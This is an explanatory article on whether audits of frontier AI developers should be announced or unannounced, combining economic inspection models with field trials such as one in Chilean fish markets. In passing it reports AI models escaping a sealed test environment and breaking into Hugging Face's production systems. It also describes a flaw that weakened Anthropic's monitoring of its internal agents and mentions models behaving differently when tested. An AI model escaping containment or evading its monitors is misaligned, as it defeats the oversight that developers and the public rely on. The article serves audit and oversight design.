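# Announced and unannounced audits of frontier AI developers' safety compliance

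## What is audited at a frontier AI developer, and what counts as notice

Frontier AI developers are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many of them publish a safety framework, which names the severe risks the developer tests for (help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, loss of human control over a model) and states what the developer will do when a model reaches a given level of risk. Twelve companies had published one as of May 2025 (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025, *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*). Customers and governments cannot observe most of the promised work, and often the board and much of the staff cannot either.

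In an audit, an independent party uses non-public information to check a developer's claims and conduct against a standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors verify a developer's claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and good industry practice. Homewood and colleagues prefer the milder word "review" for a check against a company's voluntary framework, but "audit" can cover both when discussing timing. A visit or demand for records by a public authority with legal powers, or by an auditor acting on its behalf, is usually called an inspection.

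An auditor has to find out whether a developer ran the tests, held the reviews and did the security work that it reported. If the developer knows the date of the audit in advance, it can have the logs ready and the right engineers available, but it can also spend the two weeks beforehand fixing what it neglected during the year.

### Documents, records and practices

The material an auditor examines includes safety documentation, such as safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Homewood and colleagues sketch how an auditor might check that a safety case stays accurate after release. They break this aim into controls that the auditor can mark yes or no: the company has named two people to monitor the case, it reviews its threat model every quarter, and it holds a meeting about the case after each release.

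Evaluation records are the plans, logs, results and sign-offs from a test. If a developer reports that it tested a model for hacking ability before release, the auditor can look up which version it tested, whether the safeguards were on, and whether the test ended before the decision to release. The auditor can also rerun part of the test. Brundage and colleagues expect this at the second of their four AI Assurance Levels, which rank audits by how much confidence they give.

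Governance practices are the hardest of the three to assess from documents. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists release gates, escalation routes and override controls among them. If a framework gives a safety committee the power to stop a release, the auditor will want to read the decision record for the last release and ask the people involved whether the committee saw the test results in time and whether anyone overruled it.

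Security work leaves traces in all three places, but sometimes a flaw can be found only by testing the running system. In March 2026 one staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. One finding, described in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), was that a change to a single software setting caused the system to misclassify agents' traffic, which made monitoring of that traffic much less likely. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so an auditor would be unlikely to find it in a policy document.

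Auditing a developer is different from testing a model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the usual model test, in which researchers put questions or scenarios to a system and analyse its responses. The results can be accurate about the model but misleading about the company. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer runs many versions at once, including internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, and that relaxing a filter or enabling a new tool can change the risk without changing the model. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models escaped their sealed test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught this, because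 the problem arose much earlier in development.

A saved copy of a model does not change when the developer receives notice of a test, so a tester can run it in March or June with much the same result. A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, but changing the date does not solve that problem. Everything around the model can change with the date: the filters, the monitoring, the conduct of the staff, and the choice of which version the developer hands over.

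### Four things to announce or withhold

An auditor can disclose or withhold at least four things before an audit: the date, the scope, the sample of records, and the names of the staff to interview. An audit can therefore be announced in some respects and unannounced in others, although people tend to describe it as simply one or the other.

A developer that knows an audit will cover only biological risk can leave its practices in other areas as they are. Brundage and colleagues warn that narrow scopes let organisations meet commitments "in form but not in substance", and they want auditors to be free to widen an audit once it has begun.

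An assessor can keep the sample of controls secret even when the audit date has been public for months. Homewood and colleagues describe a review in which the assessor tests a random set of controls for each objective. If the assessor draws the set on the day, the developer can prepare only by getting every control ready, which comes close to complying. This advantage is lost when the developer chooses the material. After the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' actions. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators had to request a more comprehensive set of transcripts because of limitations in the first set.

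OpenAI announced in November 2026 that staff of four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts assessors from Apollo Research, one of the four, the assessors must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to further employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. Under the announced terms, OpenAI would still have a good idea of which employees an assessor would interview, even if the assessor arrived without notice.

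### From a fixed date to permanent presence

The date itself allows more than two settings.

| Arrangement | Who or what sets the moment | What the developer knows ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | The developer | Everything, since it chose the date |
| Fixed cycle | A law, contract or framework | The date or season, months ahead |
| Event-based | A model release or an incident | The date, if the event is its own release |
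| Short notice | The auditor | The date, by hours or a few days |
| Unannounced | The auditor | Nothing until the audit begins |
| Continuous presence | Nobody; the evaluator is already there | That someone may look at any time |

The most common commitment is to audits on a fixed cycle. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to commission an independent audit every year. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) records that G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, committed to annual external audits, and that Anthropic committed to "approximately annual" reviews in the policy then in force. In 2025, Homewood and colleagues offered three options for timing (ad hoc, time-based and event-based), none of which lets the auditor choose the day. Sixteen months later, Charnock and colleagues added unannounced assessments at the evaluator's discretion. Brundage and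 colleagues reserve short-notice and unannounced inspections for their highest assurance level, which they consider infeasible for now.

The ad hoc arrangement is probably the weakest of the six. Homewood and colleagues note that a company that can choose when it is audited may choose a time when its compliance looks good. A fixed date gives the company plenty of warning but removes that choice.

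The embedded evaluator, at the other end of the range, is an outside assessor with continuing access inside the developer. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that frontier AI companies committed in September 2026 to giving outsiders employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. Notice of the date hardly matters when an evaluator is permanently on site, but the other three kinds of notice matter a great deal. Developers still strongly influence those three kinds. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* observes that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see and which risks they investigate.

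A surprise visit is possible only if the clearances and legal agreements are already in place. Charnock and colleagues mention vetting, company-managed devices, supervised workspaces and escorts as things an on-site evaluator may need. An evaluator who has to arrange these from scratch gives the developer notice, even if the contract calls the visit unannounced.

An unannounced audit can still be predictable. If an auditor makes exactly one surprise visit a year, in a week drawn at random, the chance of a visit in the first week of January is 1 in 52, or about 2%. If nobody has come by the time four weeks remain, the chance for the coming week is 1 in 4, and if nobody has come by the last week of December, a visit that week is certain. After *k* weeks without a visit, the chance for the next week is 1/(52 − *k*). This is the inspection hazard rate, the chance that an inspection comes in the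 next short period, given that it has not yet come. After the visit, the rate drops to zero until the new year, and a developer that cared only about passing could relax.

To keep the hazard rate constant, the auditor would have to draw again every week, with the same 1-in-52 chance of a visit regardless of what happened before. This would still average one visit a year, but about 36% of years would have no visit and about 26% would have two or more. A strict duty to audit every year is therefore incompatible with a constant hazard rate.

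Even without a fixed calendar, a company can predict audits that always come shortly before a model release, because it sets the release date. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major releases come roughly every 110 days. Homewood and colleagues see a possible advantage in predictable audits, since staff would be on their best behaviour when the risk is high. But problems can grow unseen between the events that trigger audits.

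### Making developers comply and informing outsiders

People often disagree about notice because they disagree about what an audit is for. One purpose is to make the developer's staff more likely to carry out the required tests and reviews. Another is to inform outsiders, such as governments, customers and insurers, about how the developer behaves. Homewood and colleagues count both among the benefits of the reviews they describe. For the first, they cite research in which employees tended to do better work when they expected an audit.

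That finding is awkward for the second purpose. If people work better because an audit is coming, the auditor sees better work than usual. Some invented figures show how large the gap can get. Say that staff obtain a required second signature on 60% of test reports in an ordinary week, and on 95% during the four weeks before an audit whose date they know. If the number of reports is the same every week, the rate for the whole year rises to about 63%. An auditor who looks only at recent reports will write down 95%. The announcement improved compliance by not quite three percentage points and left outsiders with an error of 32. (An auditor who drew reports from the whole year would get the figure right, provided nobody had backdated the signatures.)

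A temporary improvement made because an audit is expected or under way is called window-dressing. Homewood and colleagues call it "review-time behavior" and expect regular schedules to encourage it. In paper compliance, the documents meet the standard but practice does not, and this can go on all year. Unannounced audits help against window-dressing but do much less against paper compliance. If a company's quarterly threat-model review consists of a signed form, the form will be on file whatever day the auditor arrives. To check the practice itself, the auditor has to question people, watch the work or repeat a test, and the terms of the audit may not cover this. The reviews that Anthropic promised in 2025 covered, in its own words, "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

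The two purposes also conflict over preparation. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a company save money by reviewing itself first and resolving what it finds before the outside reviewers arrive. Brundage and colleagues likewise expect auditors and companies to work together, and they allow for fixes before the results are published. This makes sense for compliance, because the problems get fixed. But the published report then describes the company after the fixes, so readers learn little about the months before unless the auditor also lists what was wrong at the start.

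Advance notice can also help auditors and outsiders get information. An auditor who arrives unannounced may find that the only engineer who understands the logs is on holiday. Homewood and colleagues argue that outsiders can place more trust in long-term compliance when they know the audit schedule. If an audit is due every May and no report appears, everyone can see that something went wrong. When the dates are random and secret, outsiders cannot tell a skipped audit from one that is not yet due, at least until the auditor publishes a count of its audits.

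No published study appears to have measured how a developer's conduct or an auditor's findings vary with the amount of notice, so the size of these effects at AI developers seems to be unknown. There have been few assessments to study. Charnock and colleagues describe METR's three weeks at Anthropic as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems and the six days at OpenAI as the second. Both were short, used few evaluators and covered a narrow range of activity, and neither had a comparison visit on different terms. The measured evidence therefore comes from inspections elsewhere, such as in workplaces, hospitals and drug factories, where inspectors have long made both announced and unannounced visits.

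## Economic models of when surprise helps

Economists have written a good deal about when an inspector should give notice, mostly with restaurants, banks and aircraft makers in mind. Their conclusions depend on assumptions about penalties, records and motives. None of the models deals with frontier AI developers, and the assumptions may not fit them.

### One audit a year and a fine of $26 million

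A hypothetical developer faces one audit a year on average. The auditor sees only what staff do in the week of the visit. If staff are taking a safety shortcut that week, such as skipping a test, the developer is fined $26 million. When the visit is equally likely to come in any of the 52 weeks, the expected fine for the shortcut is $26 million ÷ 52, or $0.5 million a week.

A shortcut that saves $0.3 million a week is not worth that risk, so the developer avoids it all year. If the auditor announces the date instead, the developer complies in the week of the visit and takes the shortcut in the other 51 weeks, which saves it $15.3 million at no risk.

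Now let the shortcut save $0.8 million a week. An expected fine of $0.5 million does not stop it in any week. The developer pays the $26 million about once a year and still comes out $15.6 million ahead. A known date does stop it for one week, because nobody would pay $26 million to save $0.8 million. One compliant week is not much, but the surprise audit achieves none. (The surprise audit does catch the developer, so outsiders learn about the shortcut, whereas an auditor who gave the date sees a clean week. The deterrence sum leaves that out.)

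These calculations assume that the auditor draws afresh every week, so a run of weeks without a visit doesn't change the chance of one in the next. Under a strict rule of exactly one surprise visit a year, a developer whose shortcut is worth $0.3 million a week would comply until the visit and then cheat until New Year, averaging 26½ compliant weeks instead of 52. A developer whose shortcut is worth $0.8 million a week would cheat for the first 20 weeks and then stop, because the chance of a visit in the coming week would have risen to 1 in 32 and the expected fine to $0.81 million. It would start cheating again after the visit, averaging about ten compliant weeks a year. The strict rule therefore does worse than a steady weekly chance when the shortcut is worth little, and better when it is worth a lot. Researchers have studied in nursing homes whether real organisations track the odds this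 closely.

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, studied when surprise helps, using drivers and speed limits as his metaphor. When police can watch only a few miles of a long road, hiding may leave the chance of a ticket on any given mile too low for anyone to slow down. If they announce where they are, drivers slow down there and speed everywhere else. Lazear advises concentrating incentives when people find it hard to do the right thing. In a school, that means telling students who find learning hard exactly what the test requires. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, report him as concluding that monitoring should be predictable when it is very expensive and random otherwise.

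An auditor can concentrate incentives in certain weeks without revealing the exact date. In the example, it could announce 32 possible weeks for a visit and secretly pick one at random. Each of those weeks then has a 1-in-32 chance of a visit and an expected fine of $0.81 million, just enough to deter the $0.8 million shortcut. The developer still cheats in the other 20 weeks, but it complies in 32, compared with only one if the auditor announces the exact week. Similarly, an auditor with time to check one of 52 controls could publish a list of the 32 most important and secretly pick one to check.

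If the auditor could afford two surprise visits a year, it would not need to announce any audits. The visits would raise the expected fine to $1 million a week, which would deter both shortcuts all year.

### When the records last

So far the auditor could see only one week. Suppose instead that the developer keeps complete records that nobody can alter, and the auditor reads everything since the last visit. The developer still pays $26 million for a failed audit, however many bad weeks the auditor finds.

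A known annual audit date and a surprise date deter the shortcut equally well. With the known date, a developer that takes the shortcut all year saves $0.3 million a week, or $15.6 million, and pays $26 million. It avoids the shortcut every week, even though it knows when the auditor will come. With a surprise date, a developer that starts cheating can expect to continue for 52 weeks before the visit, so its expected savings and payment are the same.

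The shortcut worth $0.8 million a week brings in an average of $41.6 million between visits, whether or not the developer knows the dates, so neither schedule deters it. Visits every 32 weeks would deter it under either schedule, because the average gain between visits falls to $25.6 million.

This makes surprise much less valuable, but only where records accurately preserve what happened. If the developer deletes its logs after four weeks and knows the date of the annual audit, it can again go 48 weeks without complying, and the remaining logs won't show it. Backdated sign-offs and records of reviews that weren't actually done would also mislead the auditor.

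The flat fine also gives a developer no reason to comply between its first noncompliant week and the audit, because it will fail the audit anyway. A separate fine for each noncompliant week would fix this.

### Visits that motivate and visits that inform

Varas and colleagues separate the two purposes of an audit, changing behaviour and informing outsiders, and find that they call for different schedules. In their model, a firm sells a product whose quality is either high or low. Quality tends to last, and the firm's effort makes high quality more likely without guaranteeing it. The firm earns more when the public believes its quality is high. A regulator can pay for an inspection that reveals the current quality, and then publishes the result. There are no fines, so the firm works only to protect its reputation.

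If the regulator cares mainly about effort, the cheapest policy is random inspection at a constant hazard rate. A firm that knows the date has a strong incentive to make an effort just before the visit and a weak one just after. A constant chance of a visit keeps the incentive steady, so the regulator doesn't pay for a stronger incentive than it needs on any day.

If the regulator mainly wants information, it should inspect at fixed intervals, because a random visit may come when there is little to learn. As an invented example, suppose that an event that could change the firm's quality happens about once a year, and that with full effort quality is high after nine in ten such events. One week after an inspection that found high quality, the chance that it is still high is 99.8%, so a second visit would waste money. After a year the chance has fallen to about 94%, so a visit would be more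 informative. In the long run the chance settles at 90%, so waiting longer eventually adds little.

A regulator that wants both effort and information should combine fixed-date and random inspections. Varas and colleagues describe the best policy as two lists. Firms that have just been inspected go on the first list and get a "holiday" of fixed length, which may depend on what the inspector found. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some of them immediately and moves the rest to the second list, where each firm faces the same chance of inspection at any moment, however long it has waited. The policy gets closer to fixed dates as the temptation to cut corners weakens.

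They give aircraft checks as an example of fixed dates, some of which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires every 400 to 600 flight hours. Operators have their own reasons to want safe aircraft, and finding a fault early is very valuable. Some failures at AI developers may be similar. The monitoring flaw that METR found at Anthropic looks more like an oversight than a shortcut. Regular searches can find faults that nobody knows about, which fines can't deter.

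The case for fixed dates, however, depends on the firm being unable to change quality quickly. The inspector in this model always sees the product's true state. If staff collect second signatures diligently only in the weeks before a visit, an auditor who comes on a fixed date will measure those weeks accurately but learn little about the rest of the period. Periodic reviews therefore inform outsiders well about things that change slowly, such as the design of a monitoring system, but poorly about staff habits.

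### Breakthroughs and breakdowns

Whether surprise helps also depends on the kind of work. *Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024) summarises a result by Ball and Knoepfle (2023) that random inspections motivate a worker best when the task is to avoid a breakdown, while predictable inspections work best when the task is to achieve a breakthrough.

In that model, an employer hires someone for a project but can't see whether the worker is working or shirking at any given moment. Working can lead to a breakthrough, such as a discovery, while shirking can lead to a breakdown, such as an accident or a default. Either event is public and ends the project. The employer can pay for inspections, and it closes the project if the worker fails one. It wants the cheapest inspection schedule that keeps the worker working throughout.

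Shirking may or may not leave evidence. A worker's chance of passing an inspection is

exp(−δ × time spent shirking)

where δ measures how readily neglect leaves traces. If δ is 5 a year, someone who has shirked for ten weeks passes with a chance of 38%. If δ is 2 a year, the chance is 68%. Evidence never disappears once it exists, and a worker who passes starts with a clean slate.

The simplest case is a perfect inspection, in which anyone who has shirked even for a moment fails the inspection. The table compares two hypothetical jobs. Each would end for unrelated reasons after a year on average, and for simplicity a dollar next year is worth as much as a dollar today.

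| | Innovation job | Maintenance job |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of working instead of shirking | Adds breakthroughs, at one a year | Prevents breakdowns, at one a year |
| Worth to the worker of working | $1m a year | $1m a year |
| Worth to the worker of shirking | $1m a year | $3.2m a year |
| Cheapest fixed schedule | Every 36 weeks | About every 25 weeks |
| Expected inspections per project | 0.33 | 1.58 |
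| Cheapest random schedule | Every 52 weeks on average | Every 43 weeks on average |
| Expected inspections per project | 0.50 | 1.20 |

Both schedules keep the worker working, but random inspection needs 50% more visits than fixed inspection in the innovation job, while fixed inspection needs about 32% more visits than random inspection in the maintenance job.

In the innovation job, a researcher who shirks makes no breakthrough, so the project is probably still running on the known date and the researcher faces almost the full threat of closure. A researcher who works has often finished by then, and the employer does not have to pay for the visit. A distant fixed date therefore strongly deters shirking, while the employer seldom pays for a visit. Random dates weaken this advantage because some visits come early, when most projects are still running.

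In the maintenance job, a shirker may cause an accident and lose the job before the inspector comes, so only an inspection that might come soon does much to deter shirking. A constant hazard rate keeps the worker working because an inspection is always equally likely to come soon. If inspections came either almost at once or very late, a worker who got through the early period without one would know that none was coming soon and would stop working.

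If shirking and working end the project equally fast, the two schedules cost the same. This matches the lasting-records example, where the inspection date has no effect because inspection reveals all past conduct and no other factor is involved.

If inspections are imperfect because signs of neglect appear only slowly, a visit soon after another will rarely find anything new, so it is better to space visits out. Periodic inspection therefore remains best for all innovation work, and for maintenance work as long as neglect raises the risk of a breakdown by less than some cutoff. Above the cutoff, the best schedule combines periodic and random inspection. Each visit is followed by a period without inspections. The inspector comes at the end of that period with a fixed probability, and otherwise the next visit arrives at a constant hazard rate.

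The maintenance job in the table can fall on either side of the cutoff, depending on δ. With δ at 5 a year, the formulas give a quiet period of about 19 weeks. There is roughly a two-in-three chance of a visit at the end of that period, and otherwise a further wait of 24 weeks on average. With δ at 2, the best schedule is a fixed visit every 13 weeks. The work and the temptation are the same in both cases, but the evidence is fainter in the second, which favours a regular schedule.

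Faint traces in this model stay where they are, which is why its result seems opposite to the lesson from the lasting records, where surprise was valuable because evidence could be lost. If the worker can clean up the traces by working hard for a while, cramming before a known date helps, and random visits are best again when the evidence disappears fast enough. So an auditor choosing between a fixed date and a surprise visit needs to know whether the evidence is merely hard to find or whether staff can remove it in the two weeks before a visit.

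### Firms that report their own failures

An auditor may not have to discover every breach, since a developer can report its own. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) models this case. (It is the working version of Achim and Knoepfle's paper; Peter Wagner now publishes as Peter Achim.) In the model, the firm always knows whether it is complying and reports to the regulator, truthfully or not. The regulator can inspect the firm and impose fines up to a limit.

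While the firm reports that it complies, it pays nothing but faces inspections, with the maximum penalty if an inspector catches it lying. When it reports a breach, the inspections stop, and it pays a lump sum and then a steady fine until it complies again. The lump sum is lower if the breach comes soon after an inspection, because the next one is then far off and a large fine would tempt the firm to keep quiet and fix the problem before it. Wagner and Knoepfle point to a similar US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) programme, which lowers penalties for firms that disclose violations early.

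Fixed dates are less useful as a source of information when firms disclose, because the regulator already knows the firm's state from its reports. Varas and colleagues expect direct fines to push the best policy towards fixed dates. Wagner and Knoepfle find the opposite for firms that report on themselves, where a regulator that can commit to a random schedule spends less than one with a fixed calendar.

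Random inspections can cost less than half as much over time as fixed ones. Suppose that effort costs a firm $1 million a year and that the worst penalty is equivalent to losing $15 million. Suppose also that an event puts the firm's compliance at risk once a year on average, with a 90% chance of a good outcome if the firm makes a full effort. At a discount rate of 10%, Wagner and Knoepfle's formulas give either a fixed inspection every 48 weeks or a random one every 27 months on average, and the random schedule achieves that saving.

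Stopping inspections after a firm confesses makes sense in this model because the firm either complies or doesn't, and its confession shows which. A real breach at an AI developer would raise further questions, such as how long it had lasted and what else had failed, so an auditor would probably want to visit more often.

### Promises, penalties and people

Nearly all the arguments for random visits assume that the auditor carries out the visits it has scheduled. But an auditor that expects everyone to comply has a reason to skip visits and save the money, and neither the firm nor outsiders can detect a skipped visit unless they know the schedule. Wagner and Knoepfle show that a regulator that cannot commit in advance to carrying out inspections gains nothing from randomising them. It does best with predictable inspections, because each one proves that the regulator is still monitoring.

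They suggest two ways round this. One body can schedule the inspections and another carry them out, so that the body setting the dates does not bear the cost. In Germany, the European Central Bank or the national supervisor schedules bank audits, depending on the bank's size, and the Bundesbank carries them out. Or a regulator with a large pool of firms can inspect a fixed share of them at any time and publish the results. Each firm then faces a random date, while everyone can see that the inspections continue. For example, the EPA's public database covered more than 44,000 inspected facilities in the twelve months to April 2021.

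Frontier AI has too few developers for such a pool. Wagner and Knoepfle expect random inspection to be much harder to sustain in an industry with a few large firms. They mention Boeing, which by 2018 certified nearly all of its own work under FAA oversight. For AI, separating the planner from the inspector seems the more practical of the two remedies.

An auditor's curiosity can also take the place of a promise. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026), in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*, study an auditor that decides how closely to watch on the basis of past detections, while the underlying risk changes unseen. If it looks only at what seems worth checking today, it stops watching whenever things appear safe, and in the long run it does no better than an auditor that ignores the data. If it also wants to learn, it keeps watching a little even in quiet times. Potential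 offenders know this and offend less. But the benefit vanishes when they can see the same data as the auditor. A frontier developer is present at every audit of itself, so it would know much of what the auditor knows. (The offenders in this model are also a large crowd of people who each act once, which is a poor description of a company with a compliance department.)

Surprise audits also need a large fine, because the expected penalty is spread over every week in which the auditor might come. The example assumed the developer knew it would pay the full $26 million if caught. If it expects to pay only $10 million, because it has good lawyers or because a law caps the penalty, as Illinois's SB 315 does, the expected cost of cheating under a surprise schedule falls to $0.19 million a week. Even the $0.3 million shortcut is then profitable all year. An announced audit would still deter that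 shortcut in the week of the visit, with any fine above $0.3 million. Reputation may make up for a small fine, as in the model of Varas and colleagues, but only if somebody publishes what the auditor found.

Finally, all these models treat the audited firm as one person weighing gains against losses. In a real company, an engineer who skips a test to meet a deadline gets the benefit, while the shareholders pay the fine. The prospect of a surprise audit doesn't affect engineers who have never heard of it. Notice can even help employees who want to comply, since a compliance officer who can point to an audit date has a better chance of getting a busy team to finish its paperwork. Hiding a shortcut from an announced audit may also require several people to cooperate, and any of them might disclose it.

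### Is AI safety work a kind of maintenance?

The breakdown model seems to fit AI developers well. Much of what developers commit to in a safety framework is upkeep, such as keeping filters switched on and reading alerts from a monitoring system. Nobody notices when this work is done well, and neglecting it can eventually lead to an incident as serious as the Hugging Face break-in. If the model fits, it would support random visits. But this is an inference by analogy, and it has a serious gap.

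Random inspections cost less in the maintenance job because a breakdown ends the project. Shirking makes a breakdown more likely, so a worker who shirks discounts a distant inspection because the job may not last that long. OpenAI, by contrast, stayed in business after the Hugging Face incident. If neglecting safety hardly changes how long a developer stays in business, this reason for surprise mostly disappears, and a thorough inspection of lasting records would deter neglect about as well on a known date. The case for surprise would then have to rest on the risk of window-dressing, where a developer improves its compliance only for an announced audit.

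Competition might restore the reason for surprise audits. A developer that skimps on testing can release its model sooner, and if the auditor's main power is to hold up a release, skimping shortens the time in which the auditor can punish it. Mathematically, an early release then has the same effect as a breakdown, even though the developer welcomes it, because both cut that time short. It is unknown whether developers gain much time this way.

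Some safety work is closer to innovation. A team trying to invent a better test for deception in AI models can fail for months without neglecting its work, and success is easy to recognise. In the economic model, progress reviews on fixed dates suit that kind of work better.

The model also doesn't account for how bad a breakdown would be. Both of its schedules keep the worker working all the time, so neglect never causes a breakdown and the schedules can be compared only on the cost of inspections. In a model of start-up funding, an auditor that underestimates the temptation to neglect the work and visits too seldom loses some money. If the neglected task is guarding an AI model that could help someone build a biological weapon, the public bears the loss, and paying for more visits than the formula requires may be worth the money.

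## Randomised trials of audits with and without notice

The economic models predict how a calculating firm would respond to an inspection. Researchers can test these predictions in a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets which kind of audit, so any later difference between the groups is probably due to the audit. Surprise made a large difference in a trial in Chilean fish markets but almost none in a trial in Danish hospitals.

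It helps to compare announced and unannounced audits on detection and deterrence separately. An audit detects more if the auditor finds a larger share of the breaches that exist on the day. It deters more if fewer breaches happen over the year, including on days when no auditor is there. The number of breaches in an auditor's report can't measure deterrence, because it falls both when people stop breaking the rules and when they get better at hiding breaches.

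### A month of illegal fish

Pacific hake is the fish that Chileans on low and middle incomes eat most. It breeds in September, and the government bans catching and selling it that month. Most consumers buy hake at street markets, where stallholders move around in fixed groups, or circuits. A circuit might sell in one neighbourhood on Sundays and Wednesdays and in another on Tuesdays and Fridays.

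In September 2015 Chile's fisheries service, Sernapesca, agreed to inspect these markets on schedules that two economists had drawn up. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, report the results for 106 circuits in the country's five central regions, outside Santiago. They randomly assigned 83 circuits to inspections and left 23 without. Inspections followed a predictable schedule in 39 of the 83 circuits, such as Monday and Wednesday at nine in the morning. For the other 44 the researchers varied the day at random from week to week. They also randomly chose whether inspectors would come once or twice a week.

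On each visit, two officials searched every fish stall in the market. They confiscated any hake they found and fined the stallholder $200, about two weeks' earnings. The officials did not know about the study. Nobody told stallholders in either group when visits would happen, so the trial compared predictable with unpredictable visits rather than announced with unannounced ones.

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak sent mystery shoppers to the stalls so that they could measure hake sales even on days when no inspector was around. Most of the 29 shoppers were women between 40 and 50, like the markets' usual customers. They made about 900 visits during the ban, trying to buy hake and asking for it if none was on display. The shoppers did not know which markets had inspections, and the researchers never told Sernapesca who had sold them fish.

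The table gives the effect of each schedule on the share of stalls selling hake in any form, compared with markets that had no inspections. Each of the 83 circuits appears twice, once grouped by timing and once by frequency.

| Schedule | Circuits | Average visits made | Effect on hake sales (percentage points) | Cost per fish saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 39 | 2.4 | −6.0 | $13.11 |
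| Unpredictable | 44 | 2.7 | −19.2 | $4.51 |
| Twice a week | 34 | 4.1 | −7.0 | $17.79 |
| Once a week | 49 | 1.4 | −16.2 | $4.13 |

The difference in effect between predictable and unpredictable visits is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.036). The effect of predictable visits is too small to distinguish from zero. Unpredictable visits cost about 10% more to run because Sernapesca had to keep inspectors on call, but the cost per fish saved was only a third as high.

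The size of the effect is much less certain. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 38 points for unpredictable visits, although the estimate stayed between 16 and 20 points when the researchers analysed the data in other ways. Sales also fell by 36 points in the markets without inspections, so the figures describe an additional fall. Stalls in the inspected markets were somewhat more likely to sell hake at the start, possibly by chance, which may explain part of the additional fall.

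Sernapesca also made fewer visits than planned, and 31% of the circuits assigned to inspections never had one. The circuits with unpredictable schedules received slightly more visits, but the difference seems too small to explain why sales fell so much further there.

### What the stallholders learned

Stallholders on a predictable schedule could learn which days inspectors were unlikely to come. In the second half of the month they tended to move their hake sales to the weekdays and markets that inspectors had not visited, and some didn't open their stalls where they expected a visit. This evidence is weaker than the main result because Sernapesca chose which of a circuit's markets to visit, partly for convenience.

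Stallholders also learned how to get through inspections. Some hid the hake, often in a cooler behind the price board, and sold it to customers who asked. Others put it on ice and claimed it was frozen hake from August, before the ban. The law also banned frozen hake, but inspectors were much less likely to fine anyone for it. Many of these stallholders admitted to the mystery shoppers that the fish was fresh, and stalls without a freezer were, if anything, more likely to offer "frozen" hake.

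Once inspections had started, the shoppers found no stalls hiding or freezing hake in markets more than ten kilometres from an inspected one. In the inspected markets, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake at the end of the month were hiding or freezing it. After a fourth visit, almost all the stalls still selling hake were doing so.

These tricks made the inspectors' records misleading. Inspectors recorded illegal hake at 11% of the stalls they searched, about a third of the rate the mystery shoppers found. In markets with inspections but no publicity campaign, sales of fresh hake on open display fell by 17.8 points. When Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak included hidden and frozen fish, the fall shrank to 13.0 points, which they could no longer distinguish from zero. An evaluation that counted only the fish visible from the front of the stall would have overstated the benefit.

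More frequent visits may have made this worse. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain why with a model in which a stallholder can sell hake openly, sell it in some disguised way, or not sell it. The expected gains from the two ways of selling are

openly: *v* − *p*Ω

disguised: *v* − *p*Ω(1 − *g*) − *c*

where *v* is the day's profit from hake, *p* the stallholder's estimate of the chance of a visit, Ω the fine, *c* the cost of the disguise, and *g* the chance that the disguise works. Each visit raises *p*, which discourages selling. But each visit also shows the stallholder how inspectors search, which raises *g*.

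In an example with invented figures, hake brings in $30 a day, the fine is $200, and a disguise costs $3. A stallholder who expects a visit one day in four would lose an average of $20 a day by selling hake openly. If disguises work only 20% of the time, selling disguised hake loses $13 a day, so the stallholder stops. After a few inspections, the stallholder has learned where inspectors don't look, and disguises work 70% of the time. Selling disguised hake now earns $12 a day after fines and the cost of the disguise, so the stallholder starts again. Inspectors would have to visit on about half of all days to make it unprofitable.

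Stallholders can evade inspectors most easily when visits are frequent and predictable. They get many chances to see how inspectors search, and each visit on the usual day is further evidence that the other days are safe. The data partly fit this account. Once-weekly and twice-weekly inspections had similar effects early in the month, but by the end, stallholders inspected twice a week were selling more hake. Later visits also reduced sales less than early ones, especially on predictable schedules.

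However, the Chilean trial doesn't show that auditors should visit less often. The overall difference between the two frequencies could easily be chance (p = 0.28), and the researchers had not planned their tests of learning in advance. They also give no overall estimate for the combination of frequent and predictable visits. In their simulations, frequent inspections eventually do better than infrequent ones, once the stallholders have nothing left to learn. The ban lasts only a month, so the trial couldn't test this prediction.

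The researchers also tested a publicity campaign that used letters, leaflets and posters to ask consumers to respect the ban. In places without inspections, the campaign reduced hake sales by about 13 percentage points, and mystery shoppers found no vendors hiding or freezing the fish. According to *Protecting Fisheries through Enforcement and Information Campaigns in Chile*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that supported the trial, the government later expanded the campaign and Sernapesca made its inspections less predictable.

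### Surprise surveys in Danish hospitals

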